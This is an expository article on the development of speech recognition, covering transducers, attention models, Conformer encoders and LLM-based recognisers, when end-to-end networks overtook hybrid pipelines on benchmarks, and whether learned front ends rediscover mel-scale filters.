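Adding f and g before taking the exponential multiplies the two networks' scores, much as the pipeline multiplied P(X|W) by P(W). The prediction network, like a language model, bases its output only on earlier text. Graves built this division of labour into the transducer rather than leaving it to be learned. Unlike in the pipeline, a single loss trained both networks together.

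The gain over CTC was small at first. In Graves's test on phonemes, the prediction network alone predicted the next phoneme incorrectly nearly three times out of four. Graves suspected that about 150,000 phonemes were too few to learn from, and suggested training this network on a large amount of text beforehand.

A transducer can write the first words while the speaker is still talking, because its routes only move forward through the frames. This works only if the network that reads the sound doesn't need the whole recording first, and the same condition applies to CTC. Graves's original system could not do this because it read each recording in both directions. Later versions read forwards only, or looked ahead by a short, fixed amount.

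### Attention without an alignment rule

In 2015, researchers from Carnegie Mellon and Google dropped the rule that the recogniser must move forward through the sound. Chan, Jaitly and colleagues (2015), in *Listen, Attend and Spell*, trained one network, the encoder, to turn the sound into a series of vectors (lists of numbers), and a second, the decoder, to write the text one character at a time. Before each character, the decoder compares its own state with every vector from the encoder. A learned function gives each comparison a score e, and the scores become weights for an average:

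$$w_{iu} = \frac{\exp(e_{iu})}{\sum_{v} \exp(e_{iv})}, \qquad c_i = \sum_u w_{iu}\, h_u$$

Here h<sub>u</sub> is vector u from the encoder, and c<sub>i</sub> is the summary of the sound that the decoder uses for character i. With three vectors and scores of 3, 1 and 0, the weights would be 0.84, 0.11 and 0.04. Transformers later used this attention operation throughout. The equations don't require the weights to move from left to right, so the decoder could in principle write the end of a sentence while using the start of the recording.

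In practice the network learned to work through a recording in order. For "how much would a woodchuck chuck", its attention weights moved steadily forward, although they were more spread out at "woodchuck", which partly sounds like "chuck". A network could therefore learn from examples the order of speech that engineers had written into every HMM.

To turn sound into text, the network needed about 2,000 hours of voice searches and a design that helped it learn. Each of three encoder layers joined neighbouring vectors in pairs, which made the series eight times shorter. "Stop that" would shrink from 70 frames to about nine vectors, barely enough for CTC, which needs at least one per character. Without the shortening, the error rate was still much higher after a month of training. Without attention, the network memorised training transcripts and made little use of the sound.

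The decoder also didn't learn to handle its own mistakes, because during training it always received the correct previous characters. Chan and colleagues therefore replaced 10% of these with characters drawn from the network's predictions. They also tried to help the encoder with phoneme labels from an older recogniser, both before and during training, but neither attempt improved the results. Either the network had no use for knowledge of phonemes or it could already learn it from the transcripts.

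*Advances in Joint CTC-Attention based End-to-End Speech Recognition* (2017) notes that the alignment can go wrong when nothing forces it to move forward, and combines attention with CTC, whose alignment cannot go backwards. *Towards better decoding and language model integration in sequence to sequence models* (2016) makes the attention scores also depend on which frames received weight for the previous character. Both methods restore some of the constraints on alignment that Chan and colleagues had removed.

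*No Need for a Lexicon?* (2017) compares the network's encoder to the acoustic model in the older pipeline, its attention to an alignment mechanism and its decoder to a language model. This is rather loose, since the 2017 paper on CTC and attention pairs attention with the dictionary instead. The comparison also matches the parts by their roles rather than their calculations. A pipeline's language model gives probabilities that depend only on earlier words, whereas the decoder's probabilities also depend on the sound. The claim that any good recogniser must compute the same quantities as the pipeline needs stronger evidence than this resemblance.

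### Conformer encoders

CTC, the transducer and attention all turn vectors into text, and each works with almost any encoder. The early encoders were recurrent. From about 2020, many recognisers used the Conformer, which adds convolution to a transformer. Gulati, Qin and colleagues at Google described it in *Conformer* (2020). A convolution applies the same small filter at every moment of the recording. It suits local patterns, such as the burst of air in a "t", while attention can connect sounds that are seconds apart.

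The input is 80 log-mel energies per frame. One layer shortens the series of frames, and the largest version then passes it through 17 identical blocks. Each block transforms every position separately, applies attention, applies a convolution over 32 neighbouring positions, and then transforms every position separately again. The attention uses the distance between positions, so it can treat a pattern the same way wherever it occurs.

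Gulati and colleagues removed these features one after another, keeping the number of parameters the same, until they had an ordinary transformer. The WER on LibriSpeech other rose from 4.3% to 5.6%. They call convolution the most important feature, though the largest single increase came at the last step, when they removed the information about relative distance. Because each removal built on the previous ones, the test can't rank the features reliably. Still, the results show that a transformer with assumptions about time did clearly better than one without them when both were trained on about 1,000 hours of speech. These assumptions contain no phonetics. Convolution was already standard in image recognition, and the method for relative distances came from a general transformer design.

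Gulati and colleagues joined their encoder to a transducer, a design that Google had already adapted for live recognition on phones.

### Recognisers built on language models

In 2012 Graves suggested training the text side of a recogniser on text first. Many recognisers in 2026 do this. Their decoder is a large language model (LLM), a transformer trained on an enormous amount of writing to predict the next piece of text. *Qwen3-ASR Technical Report* (2026), from the Qwen team at the Chinese company Alibaba, describes a general shift from transducers and attention models to this design.

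The LLM can't use the speech encoder's output directly, because the output is usually much longer than the text and a model trained on writing can't interpret its vectors. According to *Distilling LLM Semantic Priors into Encoder-Only Multi-Talker ASR with Talker-Count Routing* (2026), a small network between the two, called an adapter or projector, solves both problems by shortening the series and converting each vector into the form in which the LLM represents pieces of text. Most LLMs then take in the converted sound alongside the written instructions and write the transcript as a continuation of both.

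The smaller parts of this chain can take little compute to train. *Measuring the Redundancy of Decoder Layers in SpeechLLMs* (2026) describes a popular recipe in which engineers take an encoder and an LLM that are already trained and train only the adapter. The LLM, which writes the transcript, then has no parameters adjusted for speech.

Qwen3-ASR-1.7B, which anyone can download, has an encoder with 300 million parameters and an LLM with 1.7 billion, nearly six times as many. The encoder reads 128 filter-bank energies per frame and merges every eight frames into one vector. This makes 12.5 vectors per second, or about nine for "stop that". The encoder's attention covers windows of one to eight seconds, so the same model can transcribe live speech or finished recordings.

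*Qwen-Audio-3.1-ASR Technical Report* (2026) describes a newer Alibaba system, from October 2026, and gives more detail about its training. Engineers started the encoder with layers copied from an LLM trained on text. They then adapted it to speech with self-supervised learning, hiding some of the frames and training the network to predict codes that a fixed random procedure had computed from the hidden sound. Next they attached an attention decoder, trained both on transcribed speech and discarded the decoder. *FireRedASR2S* (2026) and *Index-ASR Technical Report* (2026) describe the same last step with Conformer encoders.

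The engineers then connected the encoder to the LLM. At first they kept the encoder fixed and trained the adapter and the LLM on about 20 million hours of data, mainly speech with transcripts. Later they adjusted the encoder, the adapter and a small set of weights added to the LLM together. Another stage used reinforcement learning, in which the system produced several transcripts of a recording and received a higher reward for those with a lower WER. Earlier recognisers had produced many of the transcripts used to train the encoder, much as Gaussian systems had supplied the labels for the first hybrids.

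CTC is also still in use. *Qwen-Audio-3.0-ASR Technical Report* (2026) lists a CTC decoder as one of the previous version's four main components, along with the encoder, the adapter and the LLM. The decoder, which the newer version keeps, produces a quick first transcript that helps the system pick out special terms supplied by the user and find its place in long recordings.

HMMs are still used to produce training data. The Qwen3-ASR team built a separate model to find the exact time of each word and trained it on timings from the Montreal Forced Aligner, a tool that uses Kaldi's HMMs.

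This design only loosely fits the idea of a single network trained as a whole. One part has learned mostly from sound and another mostly from text, as in the pipeline, and engineers train them in separate stages before adjusting them together. But the boundary between them is less rigid, because the encoder passes on vectors whose meaning is learned in training, while the pipeline's acoustic model had to pass on scores for a fixed list of phonemes. *Rethinking Entropy Allocation in LLM-based ASR* (2026) treats the division of labour as a trade-off, since the more uncertainty about the words the encoder resolves, the less remains for the LLM.

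The table compares the designs in their usual forms. All of them still use a front end that computes energies on the mel scale or something similar, and need a procedure for choosing the output text.

| Design | Other pipeline parts that remain | Built-in assumptions about time |
|---|---|---|
| Hybrid system | HMMs, triphone states, dictionary, language model, full decoder; Gaussians to label the training frames | Each sound passes through its states in order; a few neighbouring frames are enough to identify a state |
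| CTC with letters | None required, though engineers often add a language model | Letters follow the order of the sounds; at most one new letter per frame; choices at different frames are independent once the network has read the recording |
| Transducer | None required; the prediction network does part of a language model's job | Letters follow the order of the sounds; a frame can produce any number of letters |
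| Attention encoder-decoder | None required | No rule for alignment; the encoder merges neighbouring frames; the decoder writes from left to right |
| Conformer encoder with a transducer | Same as for the transducer | Those of the transducer; local patterns mean much the same at any moment; the distance between sounds matters |
| Encoder, adapter and LLM | A language model trained on text; in some systems, a CTC branch | No rule for alignment in the LLM; a fixed number of vectors per second; the LLM writes from left to right |

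## When did end-to-end networks overtake the engineered pipeline?

An end-to-end network needs no dictionary and no HMMs, which makes it simpler than a pipeline, but for several years it was less accurate. By 2014 an end-to-end network had matched a Gaussian pipeline trained on the same recordings, but hybrid systems were well ahead of both. End-to-end networks passed the conventional pipeline in 2017 at a company with thousands of hours of transcribed speech, and in 2020 on a public collection of 960 hours. Results from before 2025 help to date the change, but they are a poor guide to how accurate recognisers are today.

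### Hybrids against Gaussian mixtures

Most early comparisons use one test set of telephone calls, which the US standards institute NIST put together in 2000. In one half, strangers discuss an assigned topic, as in Switchboard. The other half, CallHome, consists of calls between friends and relatives, who speak more casually and are harder to transcribe. Each half has 40 speakers and between 21,000 and 22,000 words.

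In 2011, Frank Seide and colleagues at Microsoft reported a WER of 16.1% on the Switchboard half with one of the first large hybrids. Two years later, Karel Veselý and colleagues tested the network's contribution more fairly by building a Gaussian pipeline and a hybrid from the same 300 hours of Switchboard and giving both discriminative training. The Gaussian pipeline scored 18.6% on the Switchboard half and 33.0% on CallHome, and the hybrid scored 12.6% and 24.1%. *Deep Speech* (Hannun, Case and colleagues, 2014) lists these results beside its own.

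The gain was at least as large on audiobooks. Lüscher, Beck and colleagues (2019), in *RWTH ASR Systems for LibriSpeech*, built a Gaussian pipeline with a WER of about 23% on LibriSpeech other. A hybrid trained on its alignments, with the same language model, scored 10.0%. Networks were clearly better acoustic models, but hybrids kept the pipeline's other parts, so these results did not show whether a network could replace those too.

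### Deep Speech

In 2014, Hannun and colleagues at the Chinese company Baidu tried to replace the engineered pipeline with a generic learning system, which they hoped would beat more complicated methods by using more data and computing. Their network had five layers, only one of them recurrent, and learned to output letters using the CTC loss. It used no phonemes or pronunciation dictionary, but an n-gram language model and a beam search still helped to choose the final text.

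Trained on the 300 hours of Switchboard, Deep Speech had a word error rate of 25.9% on the full NIST test set, and Veselý's Gaussian pipeline had scored 25.8%. A small team had therefore used the same recordings to match a type of system that took decades to develop. Deep Speech still trailed the best system of the day, as it made 41% more errors than Veselý's hybrid, which scored 18.4%.

Adding Fisher, another 2,000 hours of telephone speech, cut the network's error rate to 16.0%, which Hannun and colleagues called the best published result. The comparison favoured the network, which had trained on 2,300 hours of speech, while Veselý's hybrid had trained on 300. They also cite a hybrid trained on the 2,000 Fisher hours, which scored 19.9%, but its builders had done worse than Veselý even when both used only Switchboard. The Deep Speech figure also came from averaging four networks. On the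 Switchboard half of the test, *Deep Speech* gives 12.6% for the network and 10.4% for the best hybrid. It was too early to say that end-to-end networks had overtaken hybrids.

Baidu also tested a version trained on over 7,000 hours against four commercial services. On a mixture of quiet and noisy recordings, the network had a WER of 11.9%, compared with 16.7% for Google's, the best of the services. Baidu had made the recordings itself, and the comparison included only 176 utterances. Both systems had a WER of 6.6% on the quiet recordings, so the network's whole lead came from the noisy ones. That lead may be due more to the training data than to the design. In a separate experiment, mixing artificial noise into the training speech cut the WER on noisy recordings from 28.7% to 22.6%.

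A year later, Baidu's next system reduced the word error rate on one of the company's internal test sets from 24.0% to 13.6%. *Deep Speech 2* (2015) describes an English network trained on about 12,000 hours of speech and compares it mainly with human transcribers. Two workers from Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small jobs, transcribed each clip of about five seconds, and the more accurate transcript counted as the human result.

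| Test | Deep Speech 2 | Workers |
|---|---|---|
| Newspaper sentences read aloud (1992 test) | 3.6% | 5.0% |
| LibriSpeech clean | 5.3% | 5.8% |
| LibriSpeech other | 13.3% | 12.7% |
| Newspaper sentences read in real background noise | 21.8% | 11.8% |

The network did about as well as the workers on clearly read speech and much worse on speech in noisy places such as buses and cafés. The comparison didn't include a hybrid system, so it can't show whether the end-to-end or hybrid design was better.

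### Human parity on Switchboard

In October 2016 Microsoft announced that its recogniser had become as accurate as people at transcribing telephone conversations. The recogniser was a hybrid of neural networks and the engineered pipeline, not an end-to-end network. *Achieving Human Parity in Conversational Speech Recognition* (Xiong, Droppo and colleagues, 2016) describes triphone HMMs with 9,000 shared states, pronunciation dictionaries, a vocabulary of 30,000 words and a transducer-based decoder. Several kinds of neural network scored the sounds, more networks rescored the 500 best transcripts of each utterance, and the system combined the results into its final output. On the Switchboard half of the test, the best individual acoustic network reached a word error rate of 6.6%, and the full combination reached 5.8%.

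The claim of parity depends on the human error rate, which researchers had long quoted as 4%. Xiong and colleagues could trace that figure only to a personal communication, so they measured the rate themselves. They added the test recordings, without comment, to a weekly batch of work for professional transcribers. One person typed each recording, and a second listened and made corrections. The transcribers' WER on the Switchboard half was 5.9%, which was 0.1 percentage points worse than the machine's, or about 20 words on a test of this size.

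IBM researchers suspected that the human error rates were too high and ran their own test. In *English Conversational Telephone Speech Recognition by Humans and Machines*, Saon, Kurata and colleagues (2017) had three transcribers work independently, each spending 12 to 14 times the length of the recordings. A fourth, senior transcriber then checked their work.

| | Switchboard half | CallHome half |
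|---|---|---|
| Microsoft's recogniser | 5.8% | 11.0% |
| Microsoft's transcribers | 5.9% | 11.3% |
| IBM's recogniser | 5.5% | 10.3% |
| IBM's three transcribers, after checking | 5.1% to 5.6% | 6.8% to 7.8% |

The largest disagreement is over CallHome, and much of it comes from words that people left out. Microsoft's transcribers omitted "I" 73 times, and IBM's best transcriber omitted it 20 times. Both companies measured real human error, but their transcribers worked with different levels of care. Careful transcribers did far better than either machine on CallHome. The machines did better on Switchboard and came close to careful transcribers, but they had the advantage that 36 of the 40 test speakers also appear in the training data, some in as many as eight conversations. Microsoft's claim therefore holds only against transcribers working at their normal pace.

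IBM's recogniser was also a hybrid, and one IBM experiment shows how little end-to-end training had to offer the strongest systems at that time. Saon and colleagues gave their acoustic model extra inputs from a network trained with CTC, and the error rate fell. It fell by the same amount when they instead added only the log-mel features that the CTC network had used, so the CTC training itself had added nothing.

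### Voice search and audiobooks

Google reported a clearer win for an end-to-end network at the end of 2017. In *State-of-the-art Speech Recognition With Sequence-to-Sequence Models*, Chiu, Sainath and colleagues (2017) improved the attention design of Chan and colleagues and trained the network on 12,500 hours of spoken searches. Its word error rate was 5.6%, compared with 6.7% for Google's production system, which used separate acoustic, pronunciation and language models. On dictation, which the network had not trained on, its error rate was 4.1%, compared with 5.0% for the production system.

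The first version of the network had a word error rate of 9.2% on voice search, even with all 12,500 hours of training data. Writing pieces of words instead of single letters, and giving the decoder four sets of attention weights instead of one, lowered the rate to 8.0%. Changes in training made a bigger difference. The team fed the network its own predictions during training, penalised overconfidence and improved the coordination between computers. Together these changes brought the rate down to 6.7%, level with the production system. Training the network to minimise the expected number of word errors then lowered it to 5.8%. Using a separate language model to rerank the best transcripts cut another 0.2 points, to 5.6%.

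The amount of training speech was the same throughout, so most of the improvement came from better methods. A new version of the pipeline's discriminative training put the network ahead. The production system was a strong baseline that also used discriminative training and a second pass. The main weakness of the comparison is that nobody outside Google could repeat it, because the company's recordings are private.

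On public data, hybrid systems still did better. In 2019 Lüscher and colleagues at RWTH Aachen University in Germany trained a hybrid system and an attention network on the same 960 hours of LibriSpeech. Both used a large neural language model. The hybrid had word error rates of 2.3% on the "clean" test set and 5.0% on the "other" set, compared with 2.8% and 9.3% for the attention network. The hybrid's lead was even larger when the systems were trained on only 100 hours of speech.

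This was one of the fairest comparisons up to then, because one team built both systems carefully and published the settings. But neither system used data augmentation, which creates extra training examples by altering existing ones. A Google team had just introduced SpecAugment, which hides random bands of frequencies and short stretches of time in the spectrogram. According to Lüscher and colleagues, Google's attention network with SpecAugment scored 2.5% and 5.8%. The much smaller gap on the other test set suggests that the lack of varied examples had hurt the attention network more than the lack of a dictionary. The two attention networks also differed in other ways, so augmentation may not explain all the improvement.

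End-to-end networks moved ahead in 2020, when Google's transducer with a Conformer encoder reached a word error rate of 4.3% on LibriSpeech other, compared with 5.0% for the Aachen hybrid. It was trained on no more transcribed speech than the hybrid, but it had a newer encoder, which engineers could also use in a hybrid.

### The same encoder in both designs

*A Comparative Analysis on ASR System Combination* (Bayoumi, Schmitt and colleagues at Aachen, 2025) compared several designs, each with a twelve-layer Conformer encoder and trained with SpecAugment on the 960 hours of LibriSpeech. On LibriSpeech other, the attention network had a word error rate of 5.4% without a separate language model, while a hybrid with an n-gram language model had 6.0%. When both had neural language models, the hybrid's error rate was 4.2% after some further discriminative training, and the attention network's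 was about 4.4%. The attention network was larger, with 98 million parameters compared with the hybrid's 75 million, and was trained for 145 passes through the data compared with the hybrid's 35.

With equal encoders and only 960 hours of training speech, removing the HMMs and the phonemes made little difference to accuracy. This suggests that end-to-end networks overtook the published hybrids on LibriSpeech in 2020 largely because they got better encoders and better training before the hybrids did.

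Bayoumi and colleagues also checked whether the hybrid could correct errors made by the attention network. Combining the two, without the neural language models, lowered the WER on the test set to 5.1%. Combining two attention networks that differed only in their random starting values gave the same result. On a second set of recordings, which the team used to choose the settings, the mixed pair did better, at 4.6% against 5.1%. The hybrid may therefore have added something that a second attention network did not, but evidently not much.

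The hybrids in such tests have become simpler, and the label "hybrid" now covers systems that have lost much of the machinery that once set them apart. *Right Label Context in End-to-End Training of Time-Synchronous ASR Models* (2025) describes a way to train a hybrid's acoustic network to comparable accuracy without the usual series of stages or any alignments from another recogniser. *Analysis of Domain Shift across ASR Architectures* (2025) also finds continuity between classic hybrids and newer designs, and notes that rigorous comparisons are difficult.

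| Year | Test | Hours used by the network | Pipeline or hybrid | End-to-end network | How fair? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2014 | Whole NIST test | 300 | 18.4% | 25.9% | Equal data; the network had only simple speaker adaptation |
| 2014 | Whole NIST test | 2,300 | 18.4% | 16.0% | Hybrid used 300 hours; four networks averaged |
| 2017 | Google voice search | 12,500 | 6.7% | 5.6% | Strong opponent, private recordings |
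| 2019 | LibriSpeech other | 960 | 5.0% | 9.3% | Same team and data, no augmentation |
| 2020 | LibriSpeech other | 960 | 5.0% (from 2019) | 4.3% | Only the network had a Conformer encoder |
| 2025 | LibriSpeech other | 960 | 4.2% | about 4.4% | Same team, data and type of encoder |

End-to-end networks overtook the engineered pipeline on Google's voice searches in 2017 and on LibriSpeech in 2020. That was 11 and 14 years after CTC appeared in 2006, and three and six years after the first Deep Speech result. By either count, the networks took much less time than the roughly forty years behind the pipeline, but their builders inherited its test sets, language models and search methods, and benefited from decades of general research on neural networks.

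More data, better training, augmentation and new encoders closed the gap, and none of these depended on new knowledge of phonetics. This goes against the prediction that a network without a dictionary or phoneme labels would remain far behind for a long time. The progress fits Hanson's view about details better than one might expect, because Chiu and colleagues cut their network's errors by well over a third through a series of modest changes, without replacing its basic design.

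### Recordings from other sources

In nearly all these contests, the test recordings resembled the training recordings, which makes a recogniser look better than it will be in use. Saon and colleagues said their machine lost more accuracy on CallHome than people did partly because almost all of its training calls were between strangers. Bayoumi and colleagues add that attention models can lose more accuracy than other designs when the type of speech changes, even with more parameters and data.

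OpenAI's Whisper, an attention encoder-decoder from 2022, was an attempt to build a recogniser that works without being tuned to each test collection. OpenAI trained it on a very large and mixed collection of transcribed audio from the internet, then tested it on standard collections, including LibriSpeech, without first training it on the recordings that came with them. A system tuned to LibriSpeech learns what its readers and microphones sound like, an advantage Whisper didn't have. The test is closer to the way people use recognisers, but it measured the effect of broad training data, not of removing the hidden Markov models.

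Whisper became a common starting point for other systems. In March 2026, about a third of the open models in the main public ranking reused its encoder or architecture. A later version of Whisper, Large v3, handles 99 languages.

### The position in 2026

That ranking is the Open ASR Leaderboard, which the AI company Hugging Face runs with other organisations. *Open ASR Leaderboard* (Srivastav, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) explains its rules and gives the standings on 27 March 2026, when it covered 86 systems. The main English score is an average over eight test sets, including meetings, company earnings calls, podcasts and European Parliament speeches. The organisers run the open models on the same type of graphics processor and score all systems by the same rules.

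| System | Encoder | Decoder | Average WER | Hours of speech transcribed per hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cohere Labs Transcribe | Conformer type | Transformer | 5.42% | 525 |
| IBM Granite Speech 4.0 1B | Conformer | LLM | 5.52% | 280 |
| NVIDIA Canary Qwen 2.5B | Conformer type | LLM | 5.63% | 418 |
| Qwen3-ASR 1.7B | Own design | LLM | 5.76% | 148 |
| NVIDIA Parakeet TDT 0.6B v2 | Conformer type | Transducer | 6.05% | 3,390 |
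| NVIDIA Parakeet CTC 1.1B | Conformer type | CTC | 7.40% | 2,730 |
| OpenAI Whisper Large v3 | Whisper | Transformer | 7.44% | 146 |

The most accurate open systems join a Conformer encoder to a decoder that writes text piece by piece. The decoder is sometimes an LLM. In November 2025, Hugging Face's *Open ASR Leaderboard* (2025), a blog post by the organisers, listed three systems with LLM decoders at the top. Four months later the leader was Cohere's model, whose decoder is an ordinary transformer. By the end of April IBM was ahead again with Granite Speech 4.1, which had an average word error rate of about 5.3% according to *Open ASR* on LLM Reference, a site that collects benchmark results. Newer models have since posted slightly lower averages.

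CTC and transducer systems make somewhat more errors but are much faster. The best system with a transducer-type decoder ranked tenth for accuracy and the best CTC system ranked 34th, but each could transcribe over five times as much speech per hour as the top-ranked system.

The order at the top is weak evidence of which system is best. Cohere led the second system, a commercial one from Zoom, by only 0.05 points. *Position* (2026), a paper arguing that claims to the best result need better evidence, uses 39 models from this leaderboard as one of its cases. The organisers also cannot guarantee that no model has trained on the test recordings, and they use several test sets partly so that a suspiciously good score on one stands out. LibriSpeech clean is now too easy to separate the leaders. The best systems have error rates of 1 to 2% on it, according to Codesota's *Speech-to-text*, another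 ranking site.

None of the open models on the leaderboard has an HMM. This is strong evidence of what engineers now choose to build, but weaker evidence of what hybrids could achieve, because the leaderboard only includes systems that someone submits, and its four standard toolkits do not include Kaldi. The 2025 tie on LibriSpeech suggests that a hybrid with a modern encoder might do fairly well if it were trained on as much speech as the leading models, but no published score shows this. Most commercial companies keep their designs secret, and their systems lead in two other parts of the ranking. On recordings longer than 30 seconds, ElevenLabs' Scribe v2 had an average WER of 7.3%, compared with 9.7% for the best open system.

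Hybrids are also still in use. *Federated Heterogeneous Language Model Optimization for Hybrid Automatic Speech Recognition* (2026) describes them as widely adopted in industry because engineers can adapt the acoustic and language models separately and trace errors more easily. The paper proposes a method for hybrids, so its account may favour them. Still, Szabo's economic argument could hold in this kind of market even after the specialised system has fallen behind on accuracy.

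The claim that a specialised system will always be more accurate than a general one has failed for the engineered pipeline, but the evidence is mixed if "specialised" covers any system built for a single job. Most of the leading networks only process speech, and concentrating on fewer languages often helps. The English error rate of NVIDIA's Parakeet rose from 6.05% to 6.32% when a new version extended it from one language to 25, and that of its Canary model rose from 6.50% to 7.15% when it went from four languages to 25. But Cohere's leading model handles 14 languages, and Microsoft's Phi-4 Multimodal, which also works with text and images, scored 6.02%, slightly better than the English-only Parakeet.

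## Did the networks relearn the engineered features and speech sounds?

End-to-end networks overtook the engineered pipeline without a phoneme list or an HMM, but they might have learned equivalents of the pipeline's parts internally. It therefore remains possible that every good recogniser must compute something equivalent to those parts. The two equivalents to look for from the first half of the pipeline are energies in bands spaced on the mel scale and a score for each phoneme. Most networks receive the band energies as input, so researchers have to withhold them to find out whether a network would learn to compute them.

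### Recognisers fed the raw sound wave

Tüske, Golik and colleagues (2014), in *Acoustic modeling with deep neural networks using raw time signal for LVCSR*, removed the front end of a hybrid system in stages, training networks on MFCCs, then band energies, then the plain Fourier spectrum and finally raw audio samples. The network trained on raw samples did worse than the one trained on MFCCs, but the gap shrank a lot when the team replaced the S-shaped activation function in each unit with one that outputs zero for negative inputs and leaves positive inputs unchanged.

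A follow-up by the same group at Aachen, *Convolutional Neural Networks for Acoustic Modeling of Raw Time Signal in LVCSR* (Golik, Tüske and colleagues, 2015), used 50 hours of English speech. It reports a WER of 22.1% for a network with MFCCs, 25.5% for a network with raw samples, and 31.6% for an older Gaussian pipeline with MFCCs. The network without any engineered features therefore made about a fifth fewer errors than the Gaussian pipeline with them.

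Adding convolution lowered the raw-sample result to 23.4%. At step m, the output of filter i is

$$y_i(m) = \sum_{j=0}^{255} w_{ij}\; x_{31m+j}$$

Here x is the recording, w<sub>i</sub> is the set of 256 weights in filter i, and m is the step number, with each step 31 samples long. At 16,000 samples per second, 256 weights cover 16 milliseconds. A filter whose weights rise and fall 16 times in those 16 milliseconds responds strongly to a tone of 1,000 hertz and weakly to most others. A Fourier transform of the weights therefore shows which frequencies a filter lets through.

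The weights started at random values. After training, all but a few of the 64 filters let through only a fairly narrow band of frequencies, and about 78% of them had their centres below 4,000 hertz. If the filters were spaced evenly in hertz up to 8,000, half would be below 4,000, compared with about 76% if they were spaced evenly in mels. The network had no information about human hearing, but its filters were distributed much as they would be on the mel scale.

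Many filters in the second layer, which combined the first layer's outputs over time, had positive weights next to negative ones, so they responded when the energy in a frequency band rose or fell. The pipeline's hand-designed rate-of-change features served a similar purpose.

The network did not learn entirely from scratch, because its frame labels came from an older recogniser, as in other hybrids. Some knowledge of that recogniser's engineered front end could have reached the network through those labels.

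Google repeated the test with about forty times as much speech. *Learning the speech front-end with raw waveform CLDNNs* (Sainath, Weiss and colleagues, 2015) reports that a network combining convolution, recurrent layers and ordinary layers matched log-mel features. Weiss's slides, *Training neural network acoustic models on (multichannel) waveforms* (2015), give the figures for voice search. On clean recordings the raw-sample network had a WER of 13.7%, compared with 14.0% for log-mel input. With moderate noise both scored 16.2%, and in heavier noise the raw-sample network was ahead, at 23.5% against 24.4% with 128 filters. These results depended heavily on the rest of the network, since without recurrent layers the raw-sample version was behind, at 23.2% against 22.3%.

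With 40 filters, Google's network placed 20 below 1,000 hertz, where the mel scale places about ten. Like the ear's filters, they were wider at higher frequencies. The resemblance weakened with 128 filters. More than 80 were below 1,000 hertz, and some responded to several frequencies at once, evenly spaced like the overtones of a voice.

### Why the starting values matter

The Google result is weaker evidence of rediscovery than it looks, because its filters started as gammatone filters, a standard model of the filters in the ear, rather than at random. Engineers usually space gammatones on a scale that would put 16 to 19 of 40 filters below 1,000 hertz, depending on the frequency of the lowest one, so training may hardly have moved them.

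LEAF, a learnable front end from Google (Zeghidour, Teboul and colleagues, 2021), has the same problem. Training can adjust every step of the front end: the filters, the smoothing over time and the compression of loud sounds. But only two numbers describe each filter, its centre frequency and its width, and both start at mel values. The tests covered eight classification tasks, such as recognising spoken commands, languages and birdsong, but not transcription, so there is no WER. Average accuracy was 76.9%, compared with 73.9% for fixed log-mel features.

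After training on a large collection of everyday sounds, the filters were still close to the mel scale, apart from some stretching at both ends. Zeghidour and colleagues concluded that the mel scale is a strong starting point. The filters may have stayed near it because it was already very good, or because training was unable to move them. We can't tell which from the accuracy figures, because most of the gain came from another part of LEAF. Fixed mel filters with learned compression reached 76.4%.

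Anderson, Kinnunen and Harte (2023), in *Learnable Frontends that do not Learn*, separated the two explanations by starting LEAF's filters in four arrangements: the mel scale, a similar scale of hearing called Bark, even spacing in hertz, and random. They tested each on detecting when someone is speaking and on identifying bird species. On a scale from 0 (no change) to 1, the filters in the speech task moved by an average of 0.13 from the mel start and 0.07 from the even one. Even the random filters moved only 0.23, and their final score was clearly the worst. The evenly spaced filters did best on both tasks. If training could find the best arrangement, all four starts should have led to similar filters and scores. So a LEAF filter bank that still looks like the mel scale after training is poor evidence that the mel scale is the best arrangement.

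Starting with random weights avoids this difficulty when each weight in a filter can change separately, as in the Aachen networks. Random weights respond about equally to all frequencies, so if a filter ends up responding to only a narrow band, training must have caused it.

In the cleanest such test, Zeghidour, Usunier and colleagues (2018, *End-to-End Speech Recognition From the Raw Waveform*) trained networks on newspaper sentences read aloud. The networks output letters, which also avoided the problem of labels from an older recogniser. On the 1992 test set, log-mel input gave a WER of 6.6%, learned filters that started from models of hearing gave 5.9% to 6.3%, and learned filters that started at random gave 5.7% to 6.3%. Starting from knowledge of the ear therefore didn't help. But people still chose the framework, copying the 40 filters, 25-millisecond windows, output every 10 milliseconds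 and final logarithm from the log-mel front end. Starting the filters at random had worked badly in an earlier version of the experiment, where the smoothing step also started at random.

### Filters fitted to natural sounds

Why should a network without any knowledge of the ear arrive at similar filters? One possible answer comes from neuroscience. Evan Smith and Michael Lewicki at Carnegie Mellon asked what the most economical description of natural sounds would look like. Their model builds a recording from short waveforms, called kernels, each of which can occur at any moment and at any strength:

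$$x(t) = \sum_{m} \sum_{i} s_{mi}\; \phi_m(t - \tau_{mi}) + \varepsilon(t)$$

Kernel φ<sub>m</sub> occurs at times τ<sub>mi</sub> with strengths s<sub>mi</sub>, and ε is what the kernels don't capture. Each occurrence stands for a spike, a brief electrical pulse in a nerve. An algorithm adjusts the kernels' shapes so that as few spikes as possible reproduce the recordings accurately. *Neurobiology* (2006), a commentary in *Nature*, explains that if the ear's code is efficient, the sparsest code should predict the ear's filters.

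In *Learning Efficient Auditory Codes Using Spikes Predicts Cochlear Filters*, Smith and Lewicki (2004) found that the learned kernels were strikingly similar to the filters physiologists had measured in the inner ear, and had about the right bandwidth at each frequency. Smith and Lewicki (2006) extended the argument to the whole sound wave in *Efficient auditory coding*. According to innovations-report's *Scientists show brain uses optimal code for sound*, Lewicki said that the best code for natural sounds was the same as the best code for speech, and that cats share it.

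The algorithm was not designed to imitate an ear or a front end. If the structure of sound itself favours such filters, then evolution, engineers who copied the ear and networks trained on speech could all arrive at them separately. This explanation agrees with Richardson and Hunt's suspicion that one set of hearing-based features worked because of its statistics. It also makes relearning less surprising, since the structure that favours these filters is present in the training data. But the explanation is incomplete, because recognisers are trained to produce correct text, not economical descriptions, and the speech in Smith and Lewicki's work was American English.

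Hynek Hermansky, who invented the PLP features, argued in a 2015 lecture that speech must have adapted to what ears pick up well. His reasoning was that the ear evolved for hearing, while people speak with organs that evolved for eating and breathing. On this view too, a learner could recover properties of hearing from speech recordings alone.

### The same function from different steps

Different algorithms can produce nearly the same log-mel features from a sound. The standard pipeline cuts the sound into frames, applies a Fourier transform and adds up the energy in each band. Another method runs a bank of filters over the whole wave, then smooths the output and reduces it to one value every 10 milliseconds. Weiss calls the result basically the same thing. The learned front ends use the second method, so even where they produce the same features as the pipeline, they have not rediscovered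 its algorithm.

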